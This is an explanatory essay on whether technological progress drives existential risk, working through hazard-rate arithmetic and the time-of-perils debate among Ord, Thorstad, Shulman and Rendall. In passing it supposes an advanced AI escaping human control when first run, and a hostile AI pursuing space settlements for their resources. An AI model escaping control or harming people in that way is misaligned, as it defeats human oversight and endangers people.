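# Does technological progress drive existential risk? What the answer means for the time-of-perils view

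## Existential risk, hazard rates and the time-of-perils view

Existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an event that destroys humanity's future potential just as drastically and permanently. Philosophers and economists study how large this risk is, where it comes from and how it will change over the coming centuries. Much of their work starts from two claims: that technology is the main source of the danger, and that the danger is temporary. These claims are harder to reconcile than they first appear, and this section uses some definitions and simple arithmetic to explain why.

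The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), sorted existential catastrophes into four classes. Humanity might die out before it reaches technological maturity, the state in which a civilisation has developed nearly all the important technologies that are feasible. It might survive but never reach maturity, reach it in a form that is flawed beyond repair, or reach it in good shape and ruin its prospects afterwards. This definition excludes some disasters that most people would call the end of the world. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everybody. Under Bostrom's definition, the second war is an existential catastrophe, but the first is one only if the survivors never recover.

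Bostrom separates natural risks, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, from anthropogenic risks, which come from human activity. Humans have survived the natural risks for hundreds of thousands of years, which is evidence that these risks are small over any one century. The economics paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that natural risk is below one in 870,000 a year, or roughly one in 8,700 a century. Humanity has no comparable record of surviving engineered pathogens or advanced AI. Writers who call existential risk high give much larger figures, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for the period up to 2100.

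### From a hazard rate to a chance of survival

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write it as δ and let it vary over time. Let S be the probability that humanity has survived up to some date. Over the next short interval dt, S shrinks by δ × S × dt, because a catastrophe can only happen in the cases where humanity is still there. Adding up these small losses from a starting point of S = 1 gives the survival formula:

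S = e^(−X)

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and X is cumulative risk, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole period, or the area under the hazard curve on a graph. Cumulative risk can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. The chance of surviving the period is 37 percent when X is 1, 14 percent when X is 2, and below 1 percent when X is 5.

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, takes 20 percent a century as his working figure for a pessimistic view of existential risk. If the figure never changes, humanity has an 80 percent chance of getting through each century, and its chance of getting through ten in a row is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, which is 10.7 percent. The survival formula gives the same answer, with one wrinkle. A 20 percent chance of catastrophe over a century corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.223 per century, slightly above 0.2, since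 −ln 0.8 = 0.223. Ten centuries then give a cumulative risk of 2.23, and e^(−2.23) is 0.107. (Putting 0.2 into the formula by mistake gives 13.5 percent.)

Humanity would survive longer on average if the risk per century were lower. The table applies the same calculation to four constant levels of risk. Its last column gives the average number of further centuries humanity would complete, which is (1 − r)/r for a risk of r per century.

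| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | 100 centuries | 1,000 centuries | Average further centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.7% | 2 in 10 billion | effectively nil | 4 |
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 999 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 9,999 |

In every row, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero over time. Any constant risk above zero accumulates without limit, so a catastrophe is certain eventually.

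Humanity therefore has a chance of surviving forever only if the hazard rate falls fast enough. Suppose that risk is 20 percent in the first century, which corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.223 per century, and that the hazard rate then halves every century. Cumulative risk is 0.223 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 0.446, which gives a 64 percent chance that the catastrophe never happens. Suppose instead that the hazard rate is half its starting value in the second century, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth, and so on. This hazard rate also approaches zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so cumulative risk does too, and a catastrophe is again certain eventually. It could take a long time, since humanity would have a 52 percent chance of surviving ten centuries and a 19 percent chance of surviving a thousand centuries.

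Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that the probability of long-term survival is above zero if and only if cumulative risk is finite, which roughly means that the world must eventually become safer and safer. They apply this test only to anthropogenic risk and accept that some natural catastrophe would eventually end humanity. Thorstad uses a looser condition. In his model, risk falls after the dangerous period to a constant low level, called the post-peril risk. One value he tries is 0.01 percent a century. At that level the probability of long-term survival is still zero, but the catastrophe arrives after about a million years on average.

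### The time of perils

The time-of-perils view is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a lasting low level if humanity survives a fairly short dangerous period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) imagined a progression that might take place on many planets. Life emerges, intelligence evolves, and science then gives the intelligent species the power to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations place limits on what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish.

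Sagan thought that the Earth had reached this stage, and that for the first time in its history a species had become able to wipe itself out. He supported this with a list of dates, several of which show how long people took to notice a danger. Chlorofluorocarbons date from the 1920s and 1930s, but scientists did not discover that they attack the ozone layer until 1974. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but researchers did not understand the global consequences of a thermonuclear war until 1983. Given the range of new technologies under development, he thought people had probably created other dangers they had not yet discovered, some perhaps more serious.

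Sagan expresses the view's claim about the future most clearly when he discusses the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who had estimated how long humanity will last solely from how long it has lasted so far. Gott's method assumes that nothing is special about the present. Sagan objected that the present is special because technology has given humanity the means to destroy itself and, in the same few centuries, the means to settle other worlds. He concluded that humanity's short-term prospects are worse than Gott calculated, but that its long-term prospects are better if it survives the short term.

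Parfit's version appears in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), in a passage that MacAskill quotes at length in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). Parfit wrote that the world had never changed so fast, and that people would soon have even greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. If they act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity "will survive its most dangerous and decisive period", and its descendants could spread through the galaxy. So Parfit expected that, if people acted wisely, the danger would pass even as their powers kept growing.

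MacAskill points out that much depends on whether present risk is *unusually* high. Risk might be high today but even higher in some later century. Or it might stay high indefinitely, in which case humanity could not expect a long future. Both possibilities are consistent with the time-of-perils view that risk is high now, but they contradict its claim that risk will fall afterwards.

The mathematician John von Neumann described part of this picture nearly forty years before Sagan. In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) wrote of "a rapidly maturing crisis". He thought the industrial revolution had been able to continue because industry could spread over more territory and political units could grow along with it. By the middle of the twentieth century, technology operated on the scale of the whole Earth, and no further room was left to absorb the tensions it created. He therefore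 saw the crisis as inherent in how technology relates to geography and political organisation, rather than as the result of accidents or human errors. In a later passage, which *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* reproduces, he could find no safeguard beyond small, correct decisions made from day to day or year to year. He anticipated the claim that the present is dangerous, but he did not predict a safe period to follow and wrote that nobody could say when or how the crisis would end.

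### Three readings of the driver claim

All of these writers treat technology as central to the danger. But the driver claim, that technological progress is the main cause of existential risk, can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

On the *present* reading, technology accounts for most of the risk humanity faces today. Bostrom, for example, thinks that the great bulk of existential risk in the foreseeable future comes from human activity, and he links most of the biggest risks to possible breakthroughs in fields such as biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence. "Today's risk" here has to include the risk over the coming decades from technologies that nobody has built yet.

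On the *past* reading, technology explains why risk rose to its present level. MacAskill describes this rise when he sets out the time-of-perils view and dates the start of the dangerous era to the invention of nuclear weapons. The past and present readings usually go together, but the present reading can be true when the past one is false. If technology had removed more natural risk than it created, total risk would have fallen, but technology could still be the source of most of the risk that remains.

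On the *future* reading, further technological progress will raise the risk more.

On the time-of-perils view, existential risk is high now and will be low later. The present and past readings support the first claim by giving a recent cause, which explains why this century should be more dangerous than the thousands of centuries before it. They don't bear on the second claim, but the future reading counts against it, because if more technology means more risk, and technology keeps advancing, the hazard rate should keep climbing. Thorstad describes the difficulty as a gap between believing that risk is high and believing that it will fall. People think risk is high because new technologies have unprecedented destructive potential, and future technologies will probably be far more powerful than today's.

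Accepting the past reading does not logically require accepting the future one. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Any level has features that add to risk, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and features that reduce it, such as early detection of new diseases and better vaccines. On the past reading, the hazard rate has risen with technology up to today's level. On the future reading, it keeps rising beyond that level, whereas on the time-of-perils view it starts to fall at some higher level and stays down. The past reading is compatible with either view of these higher levels. The rise so far may still be some evidence about what happens next, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant that hope of a reversal "may seem naive" to somebody who thinks that technology has raised the hazard rate so far.

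In a weaker form of the future reading, new technology raises risk if everything else stays the same. Someone can accept this and still expect total risk to fall, if something else, such as greater wealth or better institutions, lowers it more than technology raises it. A defender of the time-of-perils view can therefore either deny that further technology will raise risk on balance or identify what will outweigh the increase. Either way, they need a separate reason for "low later", because the reasons for "high now" do not provide one.

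### State risk and transition risk

Technology can create two kinds of existential risk, state risk and transition risk. State risk accrues for as long as a technology or situation exists. A nuclear arsenal, for example, carries some chance of catastrophe every year, so if nothing else changes, keeping it twice as long doubles its contribution to cumulative risk. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, comes with the development of a new technology. An AI system much more capable than any before it might escape human control when its developers first build and run it, and humanity faces that danger once, however long it waited beforehand. The distinction matters for any argument about speed because faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of technology but does not reduce the number of transitions.

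Trammell and Aschenbrenner take their simplest example of transition risk from the economist Charles Jones, who compares risky technological development to Russian roulette. Each experiment carries its own fixed chance of disaster. The risk compounds over experiments as it did over centuries, so ten experiments at 1 percent each leave about a 90 percent chance of survival.

One technology can carry both state risk and step risk, and two recent models of AI development include both. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) counts state risk per unit of time that the most advanced systems spend at a given capability, and step risk per unit of capability gained. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the same division to a pause in development. Step risk stops during the pause, but state risk from the capability already reached continues, declining as safety research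 accumulates.

Both models assume a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during the period of rapid AI progress. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* chooses this figure to match a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. By the survival formula, the remaining 25 percent chance of survival corresponds to a cumulative risk of ln 4, or about 1.39, because e^(−1.39) is about 0.25. In the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock*, state risk and step risk contribute equally to this total, about 0.69 each. Either one alone would leave humanity a 50 percent chance of surviving, and multiplying the two chances gives 25 percent.

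## The view that technology created the danger and that the danger will pass

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, makes the fullest case for holding both claims. He describes human history as a growth in power, with agriculture, science and industry each adding to it. With the first atomic bomb, in 1945, people became powerful enough that they might be able to destroy themselves. From then on, in Ord's view, humanity was a greater threat to itself than nature was.

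Ord's main evidence from the twentieth century is the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, an American warship dropped depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine was out of radio contact, and its captain thought that war might already have begun. He ordered his crew to prepare their nuclear torpedo, and the political officer consented. On any of the three other submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to launch it. But the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board B-59, and he refused. Ord puts the chance that the crisis would have escalated to nuclear war at between 10 and 50 percent. His estimate of existential risk for the whole twentieth century is much lower, about one in a hundred, because a nuclear war would not necessarily have ended humanity.

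Ord estimates the existential risk this century at one in six. Among emerging technologies, biotechnology and AI worry him most. He expects the threats from them to resemble nuclear weapons more than climate change, because they will come from sudden breakthroughs and a few people will be able to cause a catastrophe. If humanity's power keeps growing faster than its wisdom, he expects the risk to rise next century and in each century after that. So Ord accepts the future reading of the driver claim, on the condition that wisdom does not catch up.

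Ord expects the danger to end partly because humanity is unlikely to survive this level of risk for long. At one in six a century, it has slightly less than an even chance of lasting four centuries. Ord calls this level of risk unsustainable and infers that the dangerous period will probably last no more than a few centuries, because people will either bring the risk down or destroy themselves. Somebody who expected extinction could accept this whole argument, since it concerns roughly how long the period will last and not how it will end. Ord himself thinks that humanity will probably survive. He argues that human action causes the greatest risks, so human action can address them. That makes a fall in risk possible, but to show that it is likely, Ord and others who share his view need to explain what would bring it about.

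### Wisdom

Ord thinks the problem is a lack of wisdom more than an excess of technology. He quotes Sagan, who wrote that people had become powerful "without becoming commensurately wise". Parfit also thought survival depended on people acting wisely over the next few centuries. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent. Mammal species typically last about a million years. If that were an 80-year human life, humanity, at 200,000 years old, would be sixteen, just old enough to get into serious trouble. Ord hopes that humanity will mature, as adolescents usually do.

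He develops the analogy by treating humanity, across all its generations, as a single group agent with its own character. He calls the strengths of that character civilizational virtues, which include prudence, patience, self-discipline, compassion, stewardship and unity. A patient humanity, for example, would make sacrifices now to avoid a catastrophe two centuries away. This approach is attractive partly because a group can have traits that its members lack, so humanity might become more patient even if the average person does not.

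Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, explains how institutions could make this possible. Individual scientists are biased and make mistakes, but the scientific community has routines that slowly remove the mistakes. Something similar has happened with environmental risks. Scientists noticed them, activists publicized them, and national and international bodies responded with laws and treaties, which now guide people who may never have thought about the problem. One of his examples of successful global coordination is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricts ozone-destroying chemicals. Governments agreed on the treaty just thirteen years after scientists discovered the damage, although Sagan used these same chemicals to show how slowly people notice a danger.

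Thorstad objects in *High risk, low reward* that nobody has described a mechanism. Sagan and Ord say little about what it means for a civilisation to become wise, why they expect wisdom to increase dramatically, or how that increase would quickly and dramatically reduce risk. Bostrom comes a little closer to describing a mechanism in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about advanced AI. He writes that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about abstract probabilities and global risks. Thorstad considers this hope reasonable, but he thinks such moderate and familiar trends are far too weak to cut risk by the large factor that the time-of-perils view requires. He also points out that Bostrom never says they would be enough.

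Thorstad then examines how much particular virtues could contribute, starting with unity. National governments look after their own citizens, so uniting humanity under one government that looked after everyone would strengthen the reason to reduce existential risk. Thorstad measures the change by the size of the constituency. If a country has 5 percent of the world's people, unification would make its constituency twenty times as large, so the importance of reducing existential risk would rise at most twentyfold. Even if risk fell by the same factor, from 20 percent a century to 1 percent, which is a generous assumption, it would still be a hundred times the 0.01 percent that Thorstad uses as an example of post-peril risk. Reaching that level would require a two-thousandfold fall.

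The figure of twenty rests on Thorstad's claim that many nations have at least 5 percent of the world's population, but only India and China do. The United States has about 4 percent and Russia less than 2 percent, and Ord thinks that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons still comes from these two countries' arsenals. Their multipliers would be roughly 25 and 55, which are still far below two thousand. A more serious problem is that Thorstad counts only how much more a united government would care about safety. Some risks exist because humanity is divided. The United States and the Soviet Union built their arsenals against each other, and a union of the two would have had no reason to keep them. Unity could therefore reduce the risk of nuclear war by much more than a larger constituency alone would, though it would do less about a laboratory accident or a small group of terrorists.

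Thorstad's objection about patience is harder to answer. Governments can appoint commissioners to protect future generations, or set up citizens' assemblies to represent them, and such reforms have already led to more emphasis on long-term climate risks. But the time-of-perils view requires largely impatient people to make great sacrifices for the distant future. Thorstad expects voters to reject any system of government that is much more patient than they are. Sandberg sees the same tension, since a civilisation that gives up quick improvements for safety may leave people now alive worse off. He also thinks humanity does not yet control its collective actions well enough to count as a fully autonomous agent, because no authority stands above its separate states.

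Sandberg defends the idea that a civilisation could have virtues, but that doesn't show that ours will acquire them in time. Thorstad doesn't claim that growth in wisdom is impossible, and he allows that some virtue or combination of virtues might be enough. The Montreal Protocol gives some reason for hope. But it dealt with one group of chemicals, and the wisdom Ord has in mind would have to work for every dangerous technology, for as long as humanity lasts.

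### Technological maturity

A second reason for optimism holds even if human character doesn't improve. If the number of important technologies is finite, humanity will eventually reach technological maturity, and transition risk will end because no major transitions will be left.

Suppose that twenty dangerous discoveries remain, and that each carries a 2 percent chance of existential catastrophe. Humanity then has a 67 percent chance of surviving all twenty, and it faces no transition risk afterwards. If it instead made one such discovery every century forever, an eventual catastrophe would be certain. So it matters a great deal whether the supply of dangerous discoveries is finite, which nobody knows. It also matters how long the supply takes to run out, because twenty discoveries at one a century would take two thousand years, much longer than the few centuries that Ord has in mind.

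Even if dangerous discoveries run out, state risk remains. *The discount rate is not zero* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives three reasons to doubt that existential risk will ever fall to zero: present threats linger, people keep creating new ones, and dangerous technologies keep getting cheaper and easier to obtain. Technological maturity would end the creation of new threats and might eventually stop the fall in costs, but it would not remove existing threats. People would still know how to make nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, and every other weapon discovered by then.

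Small state risks from individual technologies can add up to a serious danger. Ten technologies that each carried a risk of 0.1 percent a century would together carry about 1 percent, which would leave humanity almost no chance of surviving a thousand centuries. State risk could also grow while technology did not advance. One commenter on the essay points out that a level of risk per laboratory that is acceptable with ten high-security biological laboratories might be too high with a hundred. Similarly, a cold war among twenty nuclear powers would need much heavier policing than one between two.

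Technological maturity would help in one respect, because defenders would face a fixed list of threats and could keep building protection against each one without worrying about new discoveries. State risk would then fall if that protection became good enough to defeat the weapons available, or if institutions reliably kept people from using them. The first condition depends on whether technology favours attack or defence, and the second brings back the problem of wisdom. Reaching maturity guarantees neither condition, so it explains why transition risk would end, but another argument is needed to explain why state risk would.

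### Space settlement

Sagan concluded from the time of perils that every surviving civilisation has to become spacefaring to stay alive. A single disaster can wipe out a species on one planet, but it might take a long series of separate disasters to wipe out a species living on many planets, each with its own government and culture.

The strength of this argument depends on how independent the disasters are. Suppose ten settlements each have a 20 percent chance of being destroyed in any given century, and survivors always resettle the places that are lost. If the disasters are independent, the chance that all ten settlements are destroyed in the same century is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If there is also a 1 percent chance per century of a disaster that destroys every settlement at once, the total risk is about 1 percent per century, and it would stay at that level even with ten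 thousand settlements.

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that settling other planets would protect best against the disasters that contribute least to existential risk. Two planets are very unlikely to suffer asteroid impacts or supervolcanic eruptions in quick succession, so settlement would greatly reduce natural risk. But Ord puts natural risk at only one in ten thousand over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risk. Settlement might also protect humanity against climate change, which Ord puts at one in a thousand. If both risks disappeared, more than 99 percent of the total would remain. Most of that comes from dangers such as engineered pathogens and misaligned AI, and Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from people or machines capable of killing everyone on Earth.

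Greater distances would offer more protection. The astronomer Milan Ćirković notes that if nothing can travel faster than light, a civilisation spread over many light years might have years to prepare for a catastrophe that began elsewhere. Thorstad accepts that this may protect very distant descendants, but he thinks humanity will need many millennia to spread so far. On a pessimistic view of present risk, humanity is unlikely to survive that long. At 20 percent a century, its chance of surviving even two millennia is about 1 percent.

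Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that humanity could survive even if most settlements remained vulnerable, as long as a few did not. He first considers war. The political scientist Daniel Deudney has compared a settled solar system to the islands of Polynesia, but with hydrogen bombs. Rendall answers that weapons would take a long time to travel between settlements, giving the targets time to prepare. The settlements might also have little to fight about. Bolivia and Bhutan don't go to war with each other, he suggests, because they hardly interact.

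Rendall then turns to threats that can spread as information. He quotes Ord, who thinks that risks such as disease, war and tyranny are correlated across planets, and that a few, including misaligned AI, are almost completely correlated. Rendall answers that information needs a recipient. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or explicitly to preserve humanity, and some of their settlements would deliberately cut themselves off. Their isolation would not be perfect, but only a minority would have to succeed for humanity to have a long future.

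In the discussion under *Space settlement and the time of perils*, one commenter objected that a hostile AI could send machines to a settlement without needing anyone there to receive it. Spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, and any settlement there would be much more fragile than a city on Earth. A second commenter questioned Rendall's suggestion that some settlements might last a long time after losing modern technology. People could survive on Earth with Neolithic tools, but life on another planet would probably require technology at least as advanced as today's. A third commenter thought settlement might increase the danger. If a future technology could destroy everything from one place, each new colony would add another group of people who might build it.

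Rendall's reply does most to weaken Thorstad's objection about time. He thinks ten settlements within the solar system might be enough, so humanity might not have to wait until it reached other stars. His case is fairly good for war and disease, because distance delays an attack and isolation can keep an infection out. It is weaker for hostile AI, where he mainly argues that an AI would need strange motives to pursue a few hermits across the solar system. The commenter who raised the objection replied that an AI might want their resources. Settlement could remove some of the larger risks as well as the natural ones, but a risk of even 1 percent a century that all the settlements shared would still rule out a very long future.

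### Shulman's seven developments

The researcher Carl Shulman gave the most specific account of how risk could fall, in a reply to the essay *The discount rate is not zero*. The essay assumes that the present is at most ten times more dangerous than the long-run average, settles on a long-run risk of one in 10,000 a year, and calculates that humanity can expect to last another 8,200 years. Shulman replied that the risk is quite likely to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, and listed seven developments that would bring this about.

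| What it would mainly do | Development | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce natural risk | Wealth and technology that make people immune to natural disasters | Asteroids, supervolcanoes |
| Reduce natural risk | Space colonies | Disasters that strike only one place |
| Reduce natural risk | Cheap local production | Collapse of supply chains |
| Block attacks | Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation everywhere | Natural and engineered pathogens |
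| Block attacks | Technology that protects neutral countries from nuclear winter | Famine after a nuclear war |
| Block attacks | Aligned AI | Misaligned AI, among other threats |
| Stabilise policy | Policies that advanced technology can keep in force | War with weapons of mass destruction |

The sorting is rough, because space colonies and local production would help people recover from any disaster that left survivors, including a war. But if they protected humanity only from nature, they would add very little to its chances of survival, for the reason Thorstad gives about settlement.

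The developments that block attacks would reduce risk much more, because they address the larger risks. They also give a reason for state risk to fall, which technological maturity does not. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would darken the sky for years and cause crops to fail around the world. If neutral countries could still feed themselves, nuclear weapons could kill enormous numbers of people but would be far less likely to end humanity. Similarly, cheap sterilisation would make a pathogen less dangerous even if anybody could make one. But each of these protections is designed for a threat that people already know about. A network of pathogen detectors would do nothing against a weapon based on some other principle, and any protection would eventually fail if people stopped maintaining it.

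Shulman's argument therefore also requires stable policy. He suggests that AI systems could enforce a treaty against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He also thinks that the world will probably keep "bouncing around" between unstable arrangements until it reaches one that can maintain itself, and then stay there.

This reasoning is incomplete because extinction is permanent too, and so, perhaps, is a worldwide tyranny, which Ord would also count as an existential catastrophe. Whether humanity reaches safety or catastrophe first depends on their relative chances. If each century brings a one in six chance of catastrophe and an equal chance of settling into lasting safety, humanity has a 50 percent chance of reaching safety first. If the chance of settling into safety is only one in thirty a century, that figure drops to 17 percent. Shulman thinks that humanity is more than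 50 percent likely to reach a robustly safe state. If risk is constant, he must therefore believe that safety is more likely than catastrophe in a typical century of the dangerous period. His seven developments give that belief some support, but he does not estimate how soon each would arrive.

Shulman puts the risk remaining in the final state at about one in a million per century, leaving aside possibilities such as divine intervention. If risk could fall that low, even an uncertain prospect of reaching that state greatly raises humanity's expected lifespan. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that risk settles at one in a million per century and a 50 percent chance that it settles at the essay's figure of one in 10,000 per year. Humanity would last about 100 million years on average in the first case and 10,000 years in the second, so its overall expected lifespan would be about 50 million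 years, almost all of it from the low-risk case. Shulman cites the economist Martin Weitzman for the principle that, over long periods, the lowest plausible rate dominates the average.

Rendall defends a more modest version of the same position in a second post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*. He thinks it reasonable to assign a 5 or 10 percent probability to something securing humanity's long-term survival, whether space settlement or an unforeseen development. When a commenter asked why he had not chosen 0.5 or 50 percent, he said the figure was his subjective judgement. Rendall also points out that some feared technologies may be impossible. If a technology has a 40 percent chance of being impossible, the total risk from it cannot exceed 60 percent, however long humanity waits.

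Thorstad has conceded in a forum discussion that even a one in a million chance that a strong version of the time-of-perils view is true could, on many assumptions, make reducing existential risk enormously valuable. A 5 percent chance of lasting safety may justify great efforts to reach it, but anyone who accepts Rendall's lower figure should still expect the danger not to pass.

### Technology as cause and cure

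Greater wisdom could in principle reduce risk without any new inventions. Nearly everything else these writers rely on is technological. Humanity reaches technological maturity by developing more technology, and it would need spacecraft and life-support systems to settle other planets. All seven of Shulman's developments depend on advanced technology or on the wealth that comes with it, and he expects machines to enforce even the treaties.

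Shulman therefore has to reject the future reading of the driver claim at high levels of technology. He thinks progress raises the hazard rate for a time and then lowers it. Ord puts more weight on wisdom, but he also considers technology essential, because without it the accumulated risk of natural disasters would eventually destroy humanity. He thinks natural risk is very small, so that danger is not urgent. A more pressing problem with stopping now is that humanity would keep its nuclear arsenals and its present knowledge of biology but forgo the inventions that might make them less dangerous.

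Continuing to develop technology is also risky, because the same advances can often be used both to help and to harm people. Ord describes how tools to read and write the genetic code will bring both better medicines and the means to engineer weapons. On this view, the risk depends heavily on the order in which technologies arrive. If cheap methods of making pathogens come fifty years before cheap ways of detecting and killing them, humanity will be unprotected for those fifty years.

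## The objection that risk driven by technology should not fall

Ord and Shulman both expect the danger to pass, though for different reasons. Thorstad doubts that it will. Many philosophers believe that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value, far beyond that of work on poverty or disease. In *High risk, low reward* (*Philosophy and Public Affairs*), Thorstad argues that these two beliefs conflict unless risk soon falls to a very low level, even though a likely threat usually deserves more attention than an unlikely one.

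He grants his opponents the ethical assumptions that suit them best. He assumes that future lives count as much as present ones, that a world with more good lives is better, and that people should compare actions by their expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

### The value of one safer century

Thorstad takes his simplest model from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same existential risk, r. Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards. The expected value of the future is therefore v multiplied by the average number of further centuries that humanity completes:

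v(1 − r)/r

Now suppose that somebody can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later centuries. The chance of getting through this century rises by fr. If humanity gets through, it has had this century, worth v, and it still has a future worth v(1 − r)/r ahead of it. Together these are worth v/r, so the value of the cut is:

fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out because higher risk leaves more to remove but also gives humanity a shorter future to save, and in this model the two effects balance exactly. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20 percent to 10 percent or from 2 percent to 1 percent. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century. That is still a lot, but Thorstad points out that many real projects offer only a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe. A project that removes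 a trillionth of the risk is worth a trillionth of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

Pessimism about risk weakens the case further if the cut is measured in percentage points. Removing one percentage point of risk is worth 0.01v/r, which is half the value of a century if the risk is 2 percent but only a twentieth if it is 20 percent. In a short summary of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad says that many people in this debate may have been arguing for their opponents. Those who want more work on existential risk stress that the risk is high, but in these models a low risk would help their case more.

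Thorstad then drops the assumption that every century is equally valuable. Later centuries might have more people with better lives, so he lets value grow with the number of centuries, or with its square or cube. Cubic growth might describe a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction at a fixed speed. The table gives the value of a 10 percent cut in this century's risk.

| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% a century | 2% | 0.2% |
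|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

Growth makes cutting risk more valuable in every column, but the value rises far more for the optimist than for the pessimist. Under quadratic growth, the cut is worth about 11,000 times as much to someone who puts the risk at 0.2 percent as to someone who puts it at 20 percent.

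A longer-lasting cut in risk does not change this conclusion much either. If people today could reduce risk by 10 percent in every future century, starting from 20 percent, the reduction would be worth five-ninths of a century. A 90 percent cut in every century would be worth 45 centuries, because humanity would then last 49 further centuries on average instead of 4. Thorstad finds it very optimistic to assume that action today could lower risk in every future century, since few institutions founded today could still be doing so in a million years.

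### A dangerous period that ends

Pessimists can escape this result if risk eventually falls by itself. In Thorstad's second model, the dangerous period lasts N centuries, each with risk r, and risk then drops to a constant post-peril level. V_SAFE is the expected value of the future after that drop. The simple model's formula gives a V_SAFE of 99v if post-peril risk is 1 percent a century, 999v if it is 0.1 percent, and 9,999v if it is 0.01 percent.

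Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f again raises the chance of getting through the century by fr. Humanity then gains whatever value the dangerous period holds, which on average is v[1 − (1 − r)^N]/r, counting this century. It also gains a (1 − r)^(N−1) chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and reaching the safe future. Multiplying both gains by fr gives the value of the cut:

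fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f r (1 − r)^(N−1) V_SAFE

The first term is never larger than fv, so a cut can have astronomical value only if the second term is large. If risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century afterwards, the first term for a 10 percent cut is 0.1 × (1 − 0.64)v, or 0.036v. The second is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999v, or 15.98v. The total is about 16v, which is about 160 times what the same cut is worth in the simple model.

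Thorstad repeats the calculation for other assumptions:

| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(In the running text of his penultimate draft, Thorstad gives 160 centuries for a post-peril risk of 0.1 percent. By his own formula and table, that figure belongs to 0.01 percent.)

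The dangerous period therefore has to be short, and the risk after it has to be very low. Each extra dangerous century multiplies the second term by 0.8, so ten more centuries remove almost 90 percent of it. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20 percent chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Either can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The second is almost certain to die whatever happens, and would do better to enjoy the time left. Thorstad thinks a long time of perils would put humanity in the second person's position.

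Under the formula, pessimism about the present does not always weaken the case for safety. The factor r(1 − r)^(N−1) is largest when r equals 1/N. For a two-century period, it grows until risk reaches 50 percent a century. With post-peril risk at 0.1 percent, a 10 percent cut is then worth 2v if the risk is 2 percent, 16v if it is 20 percent, and 25v if it is 50 percent. For a twenty-century period, the factor peaks at 5 percent. In Thorstad's models, safety work loses value because of the belief that high risk will last, so someone who thinks risk is high but will soon fall can consistently hold that reducing it is extremely important.

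### From powerful technology to lasting danger

If powerful new technologies have made existential risk high, the more powerful ones to come should make it higher. Proponents of the time-of-perils view therefore again need to explain why risk that is high now would be low later.

The objection assumes that more technology brings more destructive power, and that more destructive power brings more risk. The first claim is hard to dispute, at least for the next few centuries. The second holds only if protection and restraint fail to keep pace. A modern city has electrical wiring and far more fuel than London had in 1666, but it is much less likely to burn down, because people learned to build in brick and organise fire brigades. But they learned this partly by watching cities burn, and nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe that way. So a dangerous technology can become safe as it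 develops, but past successes with smaller dangers are only weak evidence that the same will happen with existential risks.

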